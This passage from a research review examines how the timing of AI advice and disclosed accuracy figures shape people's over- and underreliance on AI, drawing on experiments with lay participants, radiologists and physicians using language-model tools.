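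If participants would have made the same 66 errors without help in the concurrent block, concurrent advice added about 7 errors, compared with 31 for conditional advice. But the first answers may not represent unaided judgment, because participants who expected the AI to flag any disagreement may have taken less care with them. That would have increased the number of shared errors.

In a task with two possible answers, conditional advice can't correct anyone when the AI is wrong, because it either doesn't appear or contradicts a right answer. When the AI is right, the advice appears only to people who have made a mistake. Its value therefore depends on whether people can tell when the AI is right to contradict them. These participants did this fairly well, switching in 59% of the cases where the AI rightly contradicted them and in 16% of the cases where it wrongly did. Schemmer and colleagues'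 participants, who judged hotel reviews, had switched to right and wrong advice almost equally often.

Kokje and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that delaying or withholding advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. The conditional experiment doesn't fit this conclusion well, because its participants rejected correct advice less often. They answered 93.2% of pairs correctly under conditional advice and about 92.3% under concurrent advice, a difference that was not significant.

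### Time pressure, explanations and poor first answers

Time pressure could make anchoring worse, because people in a hurry have less time to adjust away from the AI's answer. Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted it as overreliance when a participant gave the same answer as the AI and that answer was inferior or wrong.

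In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants worked with timers on the screen, including one that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle.

| | Overreliance | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice with the puzzle | 41% | 77% | 76 |
| No timers, advice after a first answer | 36% | 79% | 79 |
| Timers, advice with the puzzle | 59% | 74% | 41 |
| Timers, advice after a first answer | 44% | 76% | 55 |

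Without timers, neither overreliance nor speed differed significantly between the two ways of showing advice. With timers, requiring a first answer lowered overreliance by 15 percentage points and added 14 seconds per puzzle, without significantly improving accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues note that their puzzles already require careful reasoning, so a first answer may add less thought than it would in a task that people can do at a glance.

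Time pressure may also make people stick to their first answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of two-step designs by Cao and others, in which people usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to reconsider. Time pressure can therefore raise or lower reliance, depending on whether it applies to the first answer or the revision.

In an earlier puzzle experiment, participants alternated between shifts with and without timers, and those who had worked with timers kept up the faster pace after the timers were removed. In the main puzzle experiment, one group received a random mixture of no advice, early advice and late advice. Without timers, this group overrelied more on early advice than people who always received it early. A person's response to one timing can therefore depend on which others they have experienced, which is a concern for the meal and face experiments because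 the same people used several setups.

The content of late advice may matter as much as its timing. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One group saw the AI's choice and the reasons for it together with the case. Another group answered first and then saw a contrastive explanation, which compared the AI's choice with their own and gave reasons to prefer the AI's. The two groups accepted wrong advice about equally often (58% and 59% of the time). The researchers suspect that an argument against a participant's answer is persuasive enough to cancel the protection that answering first usually gives.

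That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. No group answered first and then saw an ordinary explanation, so we can't tell whether answering first would have reduced overreliance in this task. The choice of AI errors may also have hidden an effect. When the AI was meant to be wrong, the researchers had it recommend the wrong exercise that their model of lay judgment predicted people would be most likely to choose. Many participants would have picked that exercise without advice but were still counted as overrelying on the AI.

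Participants who saw the contrastive explanation after answering also felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than those who saw one with the case. Staff may therefore resist using the tool if their organization requires them to answer before seeing its advice.

A first answer can also do harm when it is worse than the advice. Joaquin studied conservatism bias, the tendency to change one's opinion too little in response to new information, in a laboratory investment task. One group received no advice, a second saw accurate algorithmic advice before making an estimate, and a third made an estimate, saw the advice and then revised. People who saw the advice first showed less of the bias than the other two groups. People who revised were not significantly more accurate than people who got no advice, because they stayed close to their biased first estimates.

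Here the commitment mechanism made people rely too little on good advice. The experiment shows the harm from underreliance, but it does not show how early advice would have affected people if it had been wrong. Early advice corrected their bias by influencing their answers, so wrong advice would presumably have led them into its errors.

Order also matters when the AI is one of several sources. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products after reading the seller's description. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order, and rated the products again after each. Half of the summaries were positive and half negative. The summary moved participants' attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after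 them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

A recorded first answer can't explain this difference, because participants in both orders rated the product before they saw the summary. The orders differed in whether participants had also read the reviews by then. Looking at independent evidence first may therefore protect people from an AI's influence at least as well as committing to an answer. The experiment measured opinions about products, which have no right answer, so a shift toward the summary does not count as overreliance.

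Participants also failed to notice some of the summary's influence. It moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. What people report about an AI's influence, like their trust scores, therefore can't replace a record of their decisions.

### Choosing when to show the advice

A researcher who wants to measure overreliance on a particular tool should show the advice at the same point the tool will. If the tool displays its recommendation immediately, the researcher should show the advice with the case and have a separate group work without AI to measure how many errors people would make anyway. A two-step design is better for identifying who abandons a right answer and on which cases. However, its participants have already committed to an answer when they see the advice, so the results may understate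 overreliance on a tool that never asks for a first answer. The researcher can check this by assigning some participants to each setup and comparing how often their final answers match wrong advice.

Conditional advice also produces a first answer for every case, but studies that use it should report the errors that people and the AI share as well as the switches. Studies of on-demand advice need to report how often people ask for it, how often they accept what they see, and how often their answers match the AI's errors across all cases. Delayed advice is useful mainly as a comparison with advice shown after a first answer. It gives participants time to think without making them record an answer, so the comparison could help separate the effect of extra thought from that of commitment, although some people will silently settle on an answer while they wait. Assigning different people to each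 timing avoids carryover from one to another.

When the aim is to reduce overreliance, the best time to show advice depends partly on how accurate the AI is. In the face experiments, the AI was right on 37 of every 40 cases. At that accuracy, if people reject one percentage point more of the right advice, they must also reject about 12 points more of the wrong advice to avoid making more errors overall. If the AI is right on 75% of cases, they must reject three points more. Holding advice back until after a first answer is therefore most promising when the AI errs fairly often, when people can do the task reasonably well alone, or when accepting a wrong recommendation does much more damage than rejecting a right one. Showing advice with the case makes more sense when the AI is far better than its users or when speed matters most.

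Of the ways to hold back advice, requiring a first answer has the most direct support. On the timed puzzles, it reduced overreliance, and the two-step condition was the most accurate of those Green and Chen tested. The requirement need not apply to everyone. In Swaroop and colleagues' exploratory analysis of the timed puzzles, the half of participants who overrelied most were 55% accurate on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% accurate when they answered first. The other half did about as well either way and worked faster when the advice came first. People who overrelied early in the session tended to do so later too, so a system could identify them and ask only them for a first answer on hard cases.

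On-demand advice suits people who can recognize when they need help, which the face-matching participants often could not do. The meal experiment provides no separate evidence that a wait helps. Conditional advice interrupts people least, since it appeared on only about 15% of the face pairs, and it helped participants correct their own mistakes. An organization considering it should first test how often its staff and its AI make the same errors, because nobody will get a warning in those cases.

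## Order of advice and judgment in studies of clinicians

Clinicians might respond to the timing of advice differently from members of the public who judge meals or faces, because clinicians know more about the task, have settled routines for it and may resent being interrupted or contradicted. Most studies of clinicians have found similar final accuracy whether the advice came before or after their own judgment, though in one experiment late advice clearly worked better. Results differ on which order makes clinicians follow the AI more.

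### Veterinary radiologists and an X-ray tool

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this advice with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the advice and could revise their answers. The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists as the correct answer, and deliberately chose many X-rays on which those experts had disagreed.

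| | Concurrent advice | Two-step design |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings marked present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings marked present | 7% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clear-cut findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clear-cut findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| X-rays on which participants found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

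Overall accuracy is a poor measure of skill here. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%, more than either group. The acceptance rates in the first row are also hard to interpret alone, because about half of the AI's flags were wrong according to the experts' majority view.

The two rows on clear-cut findings, where the researchers expected experts to agree, separate right advice from wrong advice. Radiologists who saw the advice early did slightly better when it was right and slightly worse when it was wrong. The meal experiment showed the same pattern, but much more strongly.

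The eight radiologists in the two-step design revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's. Many of the radiologists spent little time looking at the advice. The two-step group also rated the AI as less helpful for speed than the other group did, although both groups took about the same time.

### The jump at the AI's flagging threshold

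Radiologists would mark many flagged findings as present even without the AI, because the AI tends to flag things that look suspicious. To isolate the flag's influence, Fogliato and colleagues looked at findings just above and just below the 60% confidence cutoff for flagging. A finding to which the AI gives 59% confidence should look about as suspicious as one to which it gives 61%, but only the second is flagged with a red triangle. If radiologists went by the image and the confidence figure alone, the share of findings they marked present should rise smoothly through the cutoff. A sudden jump there suggests they anchored on the flag.

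With concurrent advice, radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the cutoff as present and 48% of those just above it. In the two-step design, the shares were 25% and 40%. In a statistical model that accounted for the gradual rise in confidence, the estimated jump at the cutoff was 24 percentage points with concurrent advice and 11 in the two-step design.

The two-step group added 47 flagged findings after seeing the advice, which raised its acceptance of flagged findings by only about 4 points. Most of its 11-point jump therefore probably comes from differences between the findings on either side of the cutoff, which would affect both groups. The 13-point gap between the two groups' jumps is a better guide to the extra influence of early flags than the other group's full 24-point jump.

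Nineteen people gave about 25,000 answers, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the number of people limits what the experiment can show. One unusually trusting radiologist could shift the average of a group of eight. The difference between 71% and 65% had a one-sided p-value of 0.07, which met the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but not the usual 0.05. The difference between the jumps was statistically stronger, although the method used tends to overstate certainty with so few participants.

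The experiment is reasonable evidence that early flags made these radiologists more likely to agree with the AI. It can't establish that timing has no effect on accuracy or speed, because it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either. The researchers also report that early flags barely changed how often radiologists accepted findings that need immediate care (67% against 65%), but had a larger effect on the rest (76% against 65%). They chose this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs a new test. Unlike in their daily work, the radiologists had one image per animal and no clinical notes, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

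### Physicians thinking aloud

Yin, Ngiam, Tan and Teo found a clearer benefit from late advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, published in *Management Science*, they asked physicians to think aloud while diagnosing patients. The physicians received AI advice along with the clinical information, received it after making an initial diagnosis, or received none. Those who received it after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy best. Those without AI did worst on both measures.

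The recordings help explain why. Physicians who gave a first answer worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted them, which would not have happened if they had simply stuck to their first answers.

The veterinary radiologists saw only confidence figures and flags, whereas these physicians could also examine the AI's reasoning. That may be why giving a first answer helped the physicians use the advice, while the radiologists largely ignored it. Speaking aloud could also have made the physicians more thorough than usual, so a hospital that adopts the same order without asking physicians to speak aloud may see a smaller benefit.

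### Radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight

The largest of these radiology experiments varied what information radiologists had, and used several orders of reading to check the results. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, which they revised in November 2025, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. The radiologists worked with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They gave a probability that each disease was present and recommended whether to treat or follow up. The order of reading differed between three versions of the experiment:

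- In the version with no repeats, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, 15 under each combination of AI and history. The combinations came in random order.
- In the version with long gaps, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, once under each combination. At least two weeks passed before they saw a patient again.
- In the unaided-first version, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then read them all again with it.

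The unaided-first version resembles a two-step design, except that radiologists finished the whole set before seeing any advice. Their unaided readings therefore can't reflect a memory of the AI's prediction, but this version can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading a case twice. The version with long gaps avoids this problem if the gaps are long enough. They seem to have been, because radiologists' answers moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

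Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that reading order affected diagnostic quality. This does not directly test early against late advice, because the orders differed mostly in which combination came first, and the three versions of the experiment used different radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make their diagnoses more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when radiologists were unsure or the AI made a confident prediction that a disease was absent. They reduced accuracy when the AI's prediction was uncertain or radiologists had been confident that a disease was absent.

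To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines the evidence correctly. They described a radiologist's final judgment with two weights:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own view, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

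Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The correct final odds are 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A radiologist with *b* = 0.5 multiplies the initial odds by the square root of 9, which is 3, and reports odds of 1 to 1, or 50%.

In the best-fitting model, *b* was smaller than *d*, and radiologists made a second mistake by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If the prediction is based mostly on a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, it adds little. In the example, its true additional strength might be 1.5 instead of 9, so a radiologist who discounts the AI and multiplies by 3 would still overreact.

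Agarwal and colleagues show that radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still make better decisions with it than without it, because they would move in the right direction, though not far enough. Their decisions can get worse because they also fail to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. This failure also explains how they can underweight the AI in general and still follow some of its errors.

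Radiologists' commitment to a first answer they had just given is unlikely to fully explain the underweighting. The estimates come partly from the version with long gaps, in which radiologists often saw the AI's prediction before they had ever read that patient's X-ray without it.

Clinical history, unlike the AI, improved diagnoses on average. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that radiologists who saw AI predictions and clinical history together engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI. Using the history somewhat less is sensible when a good AI has already analyzed the image, but the history's value fell by about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Radiologists might avoid this excess loss by forming a view from the image and history before seeing the prediction. The experiment varied which information radiologists had,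 so it did not test this.

### Language models before or after a diagnosis

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these comparisons to advice from language models, which can give reasons and answer questions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to collaborate on diagnoses. Seventy doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases. They then gave their answers to the AI, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

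| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, and the AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favor of answering first to 8 points in favor of seeing the AI first. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so a smaller but useful effect could exist in either direction. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a treatment decision, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

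These doctors used late advice far more than the veterinary radiologists did. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The system compared the two analyses and criticized each proposed diagnosis, and doctors then had to either revise or keep their answers. The radiologists saw a row of red triangles, which required much less of them. The trial did not report how often doctors accepted wrong advice, so its scores can't show which order produced more overreliance.

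Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to make their first diagnosis of skin conditions from photographs either before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. Both groups answered twice, and those who saw the AI first gave their second answer with the suggestion hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, either among physicians or in a parallel experiment with 623 members of the public.

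Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only on images that the AI got right. Among physicians who saw explanations written by a language model, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. The 153 physicians were spread over eight groups, so the difference is about four people. The label is also a loose measure of deference, because many physicians would have missed every image that the AI got wrong even without advice. Most saw only two or three such images, and physicians working alone named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases.

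In an endocrinology study, physicians agreed with the AI more often when its advice came late. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, gave physicians 82 difficult cases and a language model that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reviewed the AI's output, while three other junior specialists and three residents saw the output from the start. Either the physician or the AI, but not both, was right in 6% to 15% of cases when the advice came late and in 12% to 37% when it came early. Accuracy was similar in the two groups.

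This is the opposite of the result for the veterinary radiologists, but the comparison is weak. The groups were very small and differed in seniority, and the researchers do not describe assigning physicians to them at random. Reviewing an AI's output after diagnosing a case may also focus attention on that output, which would bring the diagnosis and the output closer together.

### When the AI sees the clinician's answer first

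When the advice comes from a language model, the order can change the advice as well as the person's response to it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice pasted their answers into the AI, which was instructed to analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI's advice was therefore a less independent second opinion when it came after the doctor's answer than when it came before.

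Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. The models diagnosed each case first alone and then after reading a simulated clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for the most resistant models. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, partly because they could copy it.

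A two-step experiment in which the AI reads the clinician's first answer changes the content of the advice as well as its timing. A clinician who starts out wrong may get wrong advice that confirms the mistake, and this would not be counted as a switch. Researchers can keep the advice the same in both orders by generating it from the case alone and hiding it until the clinician has answered.

### Rejecting correct advice

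In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used fixed suggestions of this kind. Ninety-seven doctors, most of them kidney specialists, listed up to three possible diagnoses for each of a series of complex written cases. Those with AI help answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answers.

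Only 1 of 69 right first answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to include right answers that the AI confirmed, so doctors may have switched somewhat more often when wrong advice contradicted them. The larger problem was that doctors rejected good advice. They corrected only 85 (48%) of the 178 wrong first answers for which the AI's suggestion was right. With AI help, their final lists included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

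They still did better than the doctors without AI, who listed the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of cases. However, the AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, well below the other group's rate even though the researchers had assigned doctors to groups at random. Like the face-matching participants, these doctors may have taken less care with a first answer because they knew help was coming. If so, comparing their answers before and after the advice exaggerates how much the AI helped.

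Based on the veterinary figures, a clinic could accept fewer AI errors and still diagnose worse. Suppose the AI is right on 940 of 1,000 findings, close to its overall accuracy in that experiment, and radiologists are as accurate as they were on clear-cut findings. Those who answer first would accept about 20 of the AI's 60 errors, and those with concurrent advice about 23. But those who answer first would also reject about 56 of the 940 right answers, compared with about 38 for those with concurrent advice. In total, they would make roughly 77 errors, compared with roughly 60 for the concurrent group.

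The rates behind this calculation are uncertain, and some errors are more serious than others. When the AI was right, radiologists who answered before seeing its advice missed 8% of the findings present, compared with 11% for those with concurrent advice, and most of their additional errors were false alarms. A clinic that considers a missed disease much worse than an unnecessary follow-up could reasonably prefer that radiologists answer first, even if they make more errors in total.

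Experienced clinicians may also reject late advice because it seems to challenge their professional standing. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialize in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from video using both orders. Answering first helped on cases of medium difficulty, where disagreement from the AI led them to reconsider. On difficult cases it could lower their performance, which the researchers attribute to this resistance. Concurrent advice provoked less resistance but carried a risk of automation bias on simpler cases. To get both benefits, a hospital would have to judge a case's difficulty before deciding when to show the advice, and first answers are most likely to be wrong on the hardest cases.

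## Telling participants how accurate the AI is

In experiments with members of the public, telling participants that the AI has a high accuracy rate has usually made them follow its advice more often. Giving them a middling rate has often changed little, apparently because people who aren't given a rate already assume that the AI is fairly good.

### What the experimenter can disclose

The simplest option is to tell participants nothing about the AI's accuracy. This shows how people treat a tool of unknown quality, but each participant then relies on a guess about its accuracy that the experimenter can't see. The guess may come from past experience with AI or, as Lu and Yin found, from how often the AI agrees with the participant.

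Telling participants the AI's true accuracy on the cases in the session gives them all the same correct information. This suits a study of a tool that will come with a reliable accuracy figure. To measure the figure's effect, the experimenter also needs a group that isn't told it.

Researchers can separate the effect of what participants are told about an AI's accuracy from the effect of what they see by stating a figure that differs from its accuracy on the cases shown. If two large, randomly assigned groups get identical advice but are told different accuracy figures, a clear difference in reliance must come from the figures.

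Participants can use confidence scores for each case to identify which recommendations to doubt, but only if the AI is right more often when its confidence is higher. The experimenter should check that this holds for the cases in the study.

A stated accuracy that differs from the AI's accuracy in the session can still be true, because it may come from a test on other cases. It is deceptive if the AI never achieved it in any test. The case is less clear when the experimenter reports a real test result but picks cases on which the AI does much worse, because participants will reasonably expect the session to resemble the test and the experimenter knows it won't. Such a study should at least explain the mismatch to participants afterwards.

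### Identical advice with different accuracy figures

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on the effect of stated accuracy, with a two-step design. Participants read about someone at a real speed-dating event, including how that person rated their date, and predicted whether the person wanted to see the date again.

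In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged the same 40 cases and saw the same predictions. The instructions either left out the AI's accuracy or gave it as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large data set, and the screen repeated the figure with every prediction. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that achieved these scores on 500 other speed daters. They then chose 40 cases on which all four models made the same predictions. But the AI was right on only 80% of those cases, so the two highest figures may have led participants to expect more correct predictions than they got.

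After 20 cases, participants saw their own score and the AI's score of 80%. They never learned which individual answers were right.

Before the feedback, participants shown a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% followed the AI more often than those shown 60%, 70% or no figure, but the effect was modest. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarizes the results as a rise in agreement from about 75% to 80%. It also reports that the switch fraction was about 30% without a stated accuracy and that a figure of 60% or 70% did not change it.

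Yin and colleagues measured the effect's size with eta squared, the share of the total variation among participants that is due to differences between the groups' averages. It is 0 if all the groups have the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group behaves identically.

| Effect of stated accuracy (eta squared) | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
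| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

The stated accuracy therefore accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% after it. The rest came from other sources, such as differences in how readily people change their minds. If there had been only two groups, of equal size, an eta squared of 0.061 would mean their averages were about half a standard deviation apart, and 0.014 would mean about a quarter.

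The feedback shrank the effect of stated accuracy, but the effect remained statistically significant, although He et al. describe it as canceled. Agreement with the AI rose after the feedback at every stated accuracy, even among participants who had been shown 95% and then learned that the AI had scored 80%. The smaller effect therefore doesn't mean that people relied on the AI less.

The experiment also varied pay. Some participants received a flat $1.50, while others could earn up to $4 more, at 10 cents for each correct final answer. Yin and colleagues found no significant effect of the bonus on switching, agreement or trust, before or after the feedback. This makes it less likely that carelessness explains the other results, but a test with only a few dollars at stake is weak evidence about decisions with serious consequences.

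### When the AI does better or worse than its figure

The second experiment tested whether the stated accuracy still affects reliance when the AI performs very well or very badly. The AI was right on 55% of the cases in one version and on all of them in the other. The 757 participants saw a stated accuracy of either 60% or 90%. Before the feedback, the higher figure increased reliance in both versions. Afterwards, it did so only in the version where the AI was always right.

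The two versions used different cases, so the researchers couldn't compare reliance between them. They fixed this in the third experiment, in which 1,042 people saw an AI that was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases. Everyone then saw the same advice on the last 20 cases, and 80% of it was right. The stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

Participants followed the AI more on the last 20 cases if it had done better on the first 20, whatever accuracy they had been told. The stated accuracy also affected how much they followed it, even for the AI that had scored 55%.

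| AI's score in the feedback | Did a figure of 90% still raise reliance compared with 60%? | Compared with 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Not detectably | Yes |
| 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | Yes | Yes |

Yin and colleagues suspect that the results for 55% differ because the third experiment had a wider gap between the stated accuracies. If so, a poor record weakens the effect of a high stated accuracy but does not eliminate it, and a small study could easily miss the remaining effect.

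They also examined why reliance rose after feedback in the first experiment. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the AI on the first 20 cases, so nearly everyone learned that the AI had outscored them. The data fit the idea that people compare the AI's score with their own. For example, 75 participants on flat pay had seen a stated accuracy of 60% and scored between that and the AI's 80%. Their switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points after the feedback, though it should have fallen if they had been comparing their own scores with the stated accuracy.

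The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who had seen an accuracy figure of 90% and then learned that the AI had scored 55% did not follow it significantly more, even if their own score was lower. A large enough disappointment may outweigh people's comparison of the AI's score with their own. This analysis was exploratory, and because the feedback screen showed both scores at once, the experiment can't show how people would have reacted to the AI's score alone.

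### Why overreliance and underreliance move together

Yin and colleagues' measures don't separate right advice from wrong, so their results don't show whether a high accuracy figure made decisions better or worse. It could easily do both. A single overall figure doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, so someone who takes a figure of 95% seriously has a reason to accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

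In this invented example, an AI advises on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right on 80. One group of participants sees no accuracy figure, and another sees a figure of 95%.

| | No figure | Stated accuracy of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct final answers | 56 + 12 = 68 | 68 + 8 = 76 |

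Overreliance rises from 40% to 60%, and underreliance falls from 30% to 15%. Participants told the AI's accuracy accept four more wrong recommendations but 12 more correct ones, so they get eight more cases right. If a paper reported only how participants responded to wrong advice, disclosing the accuracy would appear harmful.

Whether accuracy rises depends on how good the AI is. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, the figure in this example helps when:

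*a* × 15 > (1 − *a*) × 20

This holds when the AI is right in more than about 57% of cases. If it were right in half of them, the same changes in behavior would lower participants' accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. With an AI that is right in 80% of cases, telling participants its accuracy does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

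In Guo and colleagues' terms, telling participants the AI's overall accuracy can reduce the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, but it does not directly reduce the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

### True and false figures for an AI that detects fake faces

In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) gave some participants false figures for the AI's accuracy. Participants decided whether each photograph showed a real person or a computer-generated face. After judging 18 images without help, they judged 18 more with the AI's verdict displayed above the image. The advice was therefore concurrent, unlike in the two-step design that Yin and colleagues used.

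One AI was right 60% of the time and another 90%. The researchers told each participant that their AI was either 60% or 90% accurate, whether or not that was true, and assigned 50 people to each of the four combinations of actual and stated accuracy. They had earlier collected the data from participants who were told no figure. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, which is possible because the task has only two answers.

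| AI's real accuracy | Figure shown | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 60% | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 56% | 63% | 45% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 61% | 60% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | None | 63% | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62% | 62% | 64% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | 65% | 67% | 51% |

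For both AIs, participants who saw the higher figure accepted more advice, both right and wrong, than those who saw the lower one, as in the invented example. But the differences are only one to four percentage points, and Boyd and colleagues report no significance tests. Agreement rates varied widely within each group, so chance alone could produce gaps this size between groups of 50.

Boyd and colleagues conclude that knowing the AI's accuracy improves people's performance. Their average results support this weakly for the AI that was right 90% of the time and not at all for the less accurate one. With the more accurate AI, underreliance was a larger problem than overreliance. Participants who were correctly told that it was right 90% of the time still rejected about a third of its right answers. They reached 65% accuracy, but would have reached 90% by always following its advice.

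### Figures that fall short of expectations

An accuracy figure can also lower reliance if the AI is less accurate than people assumed. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked 545 people to read transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and to pick the one telling the truth. Participants judged five transcripts alone, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it.

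The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. Only half of the participants learned this score before deciding whether to switch. The score described the AI's accuracy on these same five transcripts, not on an earlier test, so there was no doubt that it applied. The switching rates below are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant already agreed with the AI, so they are lower than switch fractions.

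| AI's accuracy | Switched, no figure | Switched, true figure | Final accuracy, no figure | Final accuracy, true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When participants weren't told how accurate the AI was, they switched to its answer about equally often whether it was accurate or not. Telling them its true accuracy made them switch less often to the answers of the two less accurate AIs, but made no significant difference for the most accurate one.

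The researchers' explanation is that people expected the AI to be right on about three of the five transcripts, so a stated accuracy of 60% matched their expectations, while 20% and 40% fell short. Extra groups, who were asked for their estimates before seeing the AI's guesses and with money at stake, gave answers similar to those of participants asked after the task. But asking beforehand changed how people responded to the least accurate AI, so an experimenter who wants to know what participants expect should probably ask at the end.

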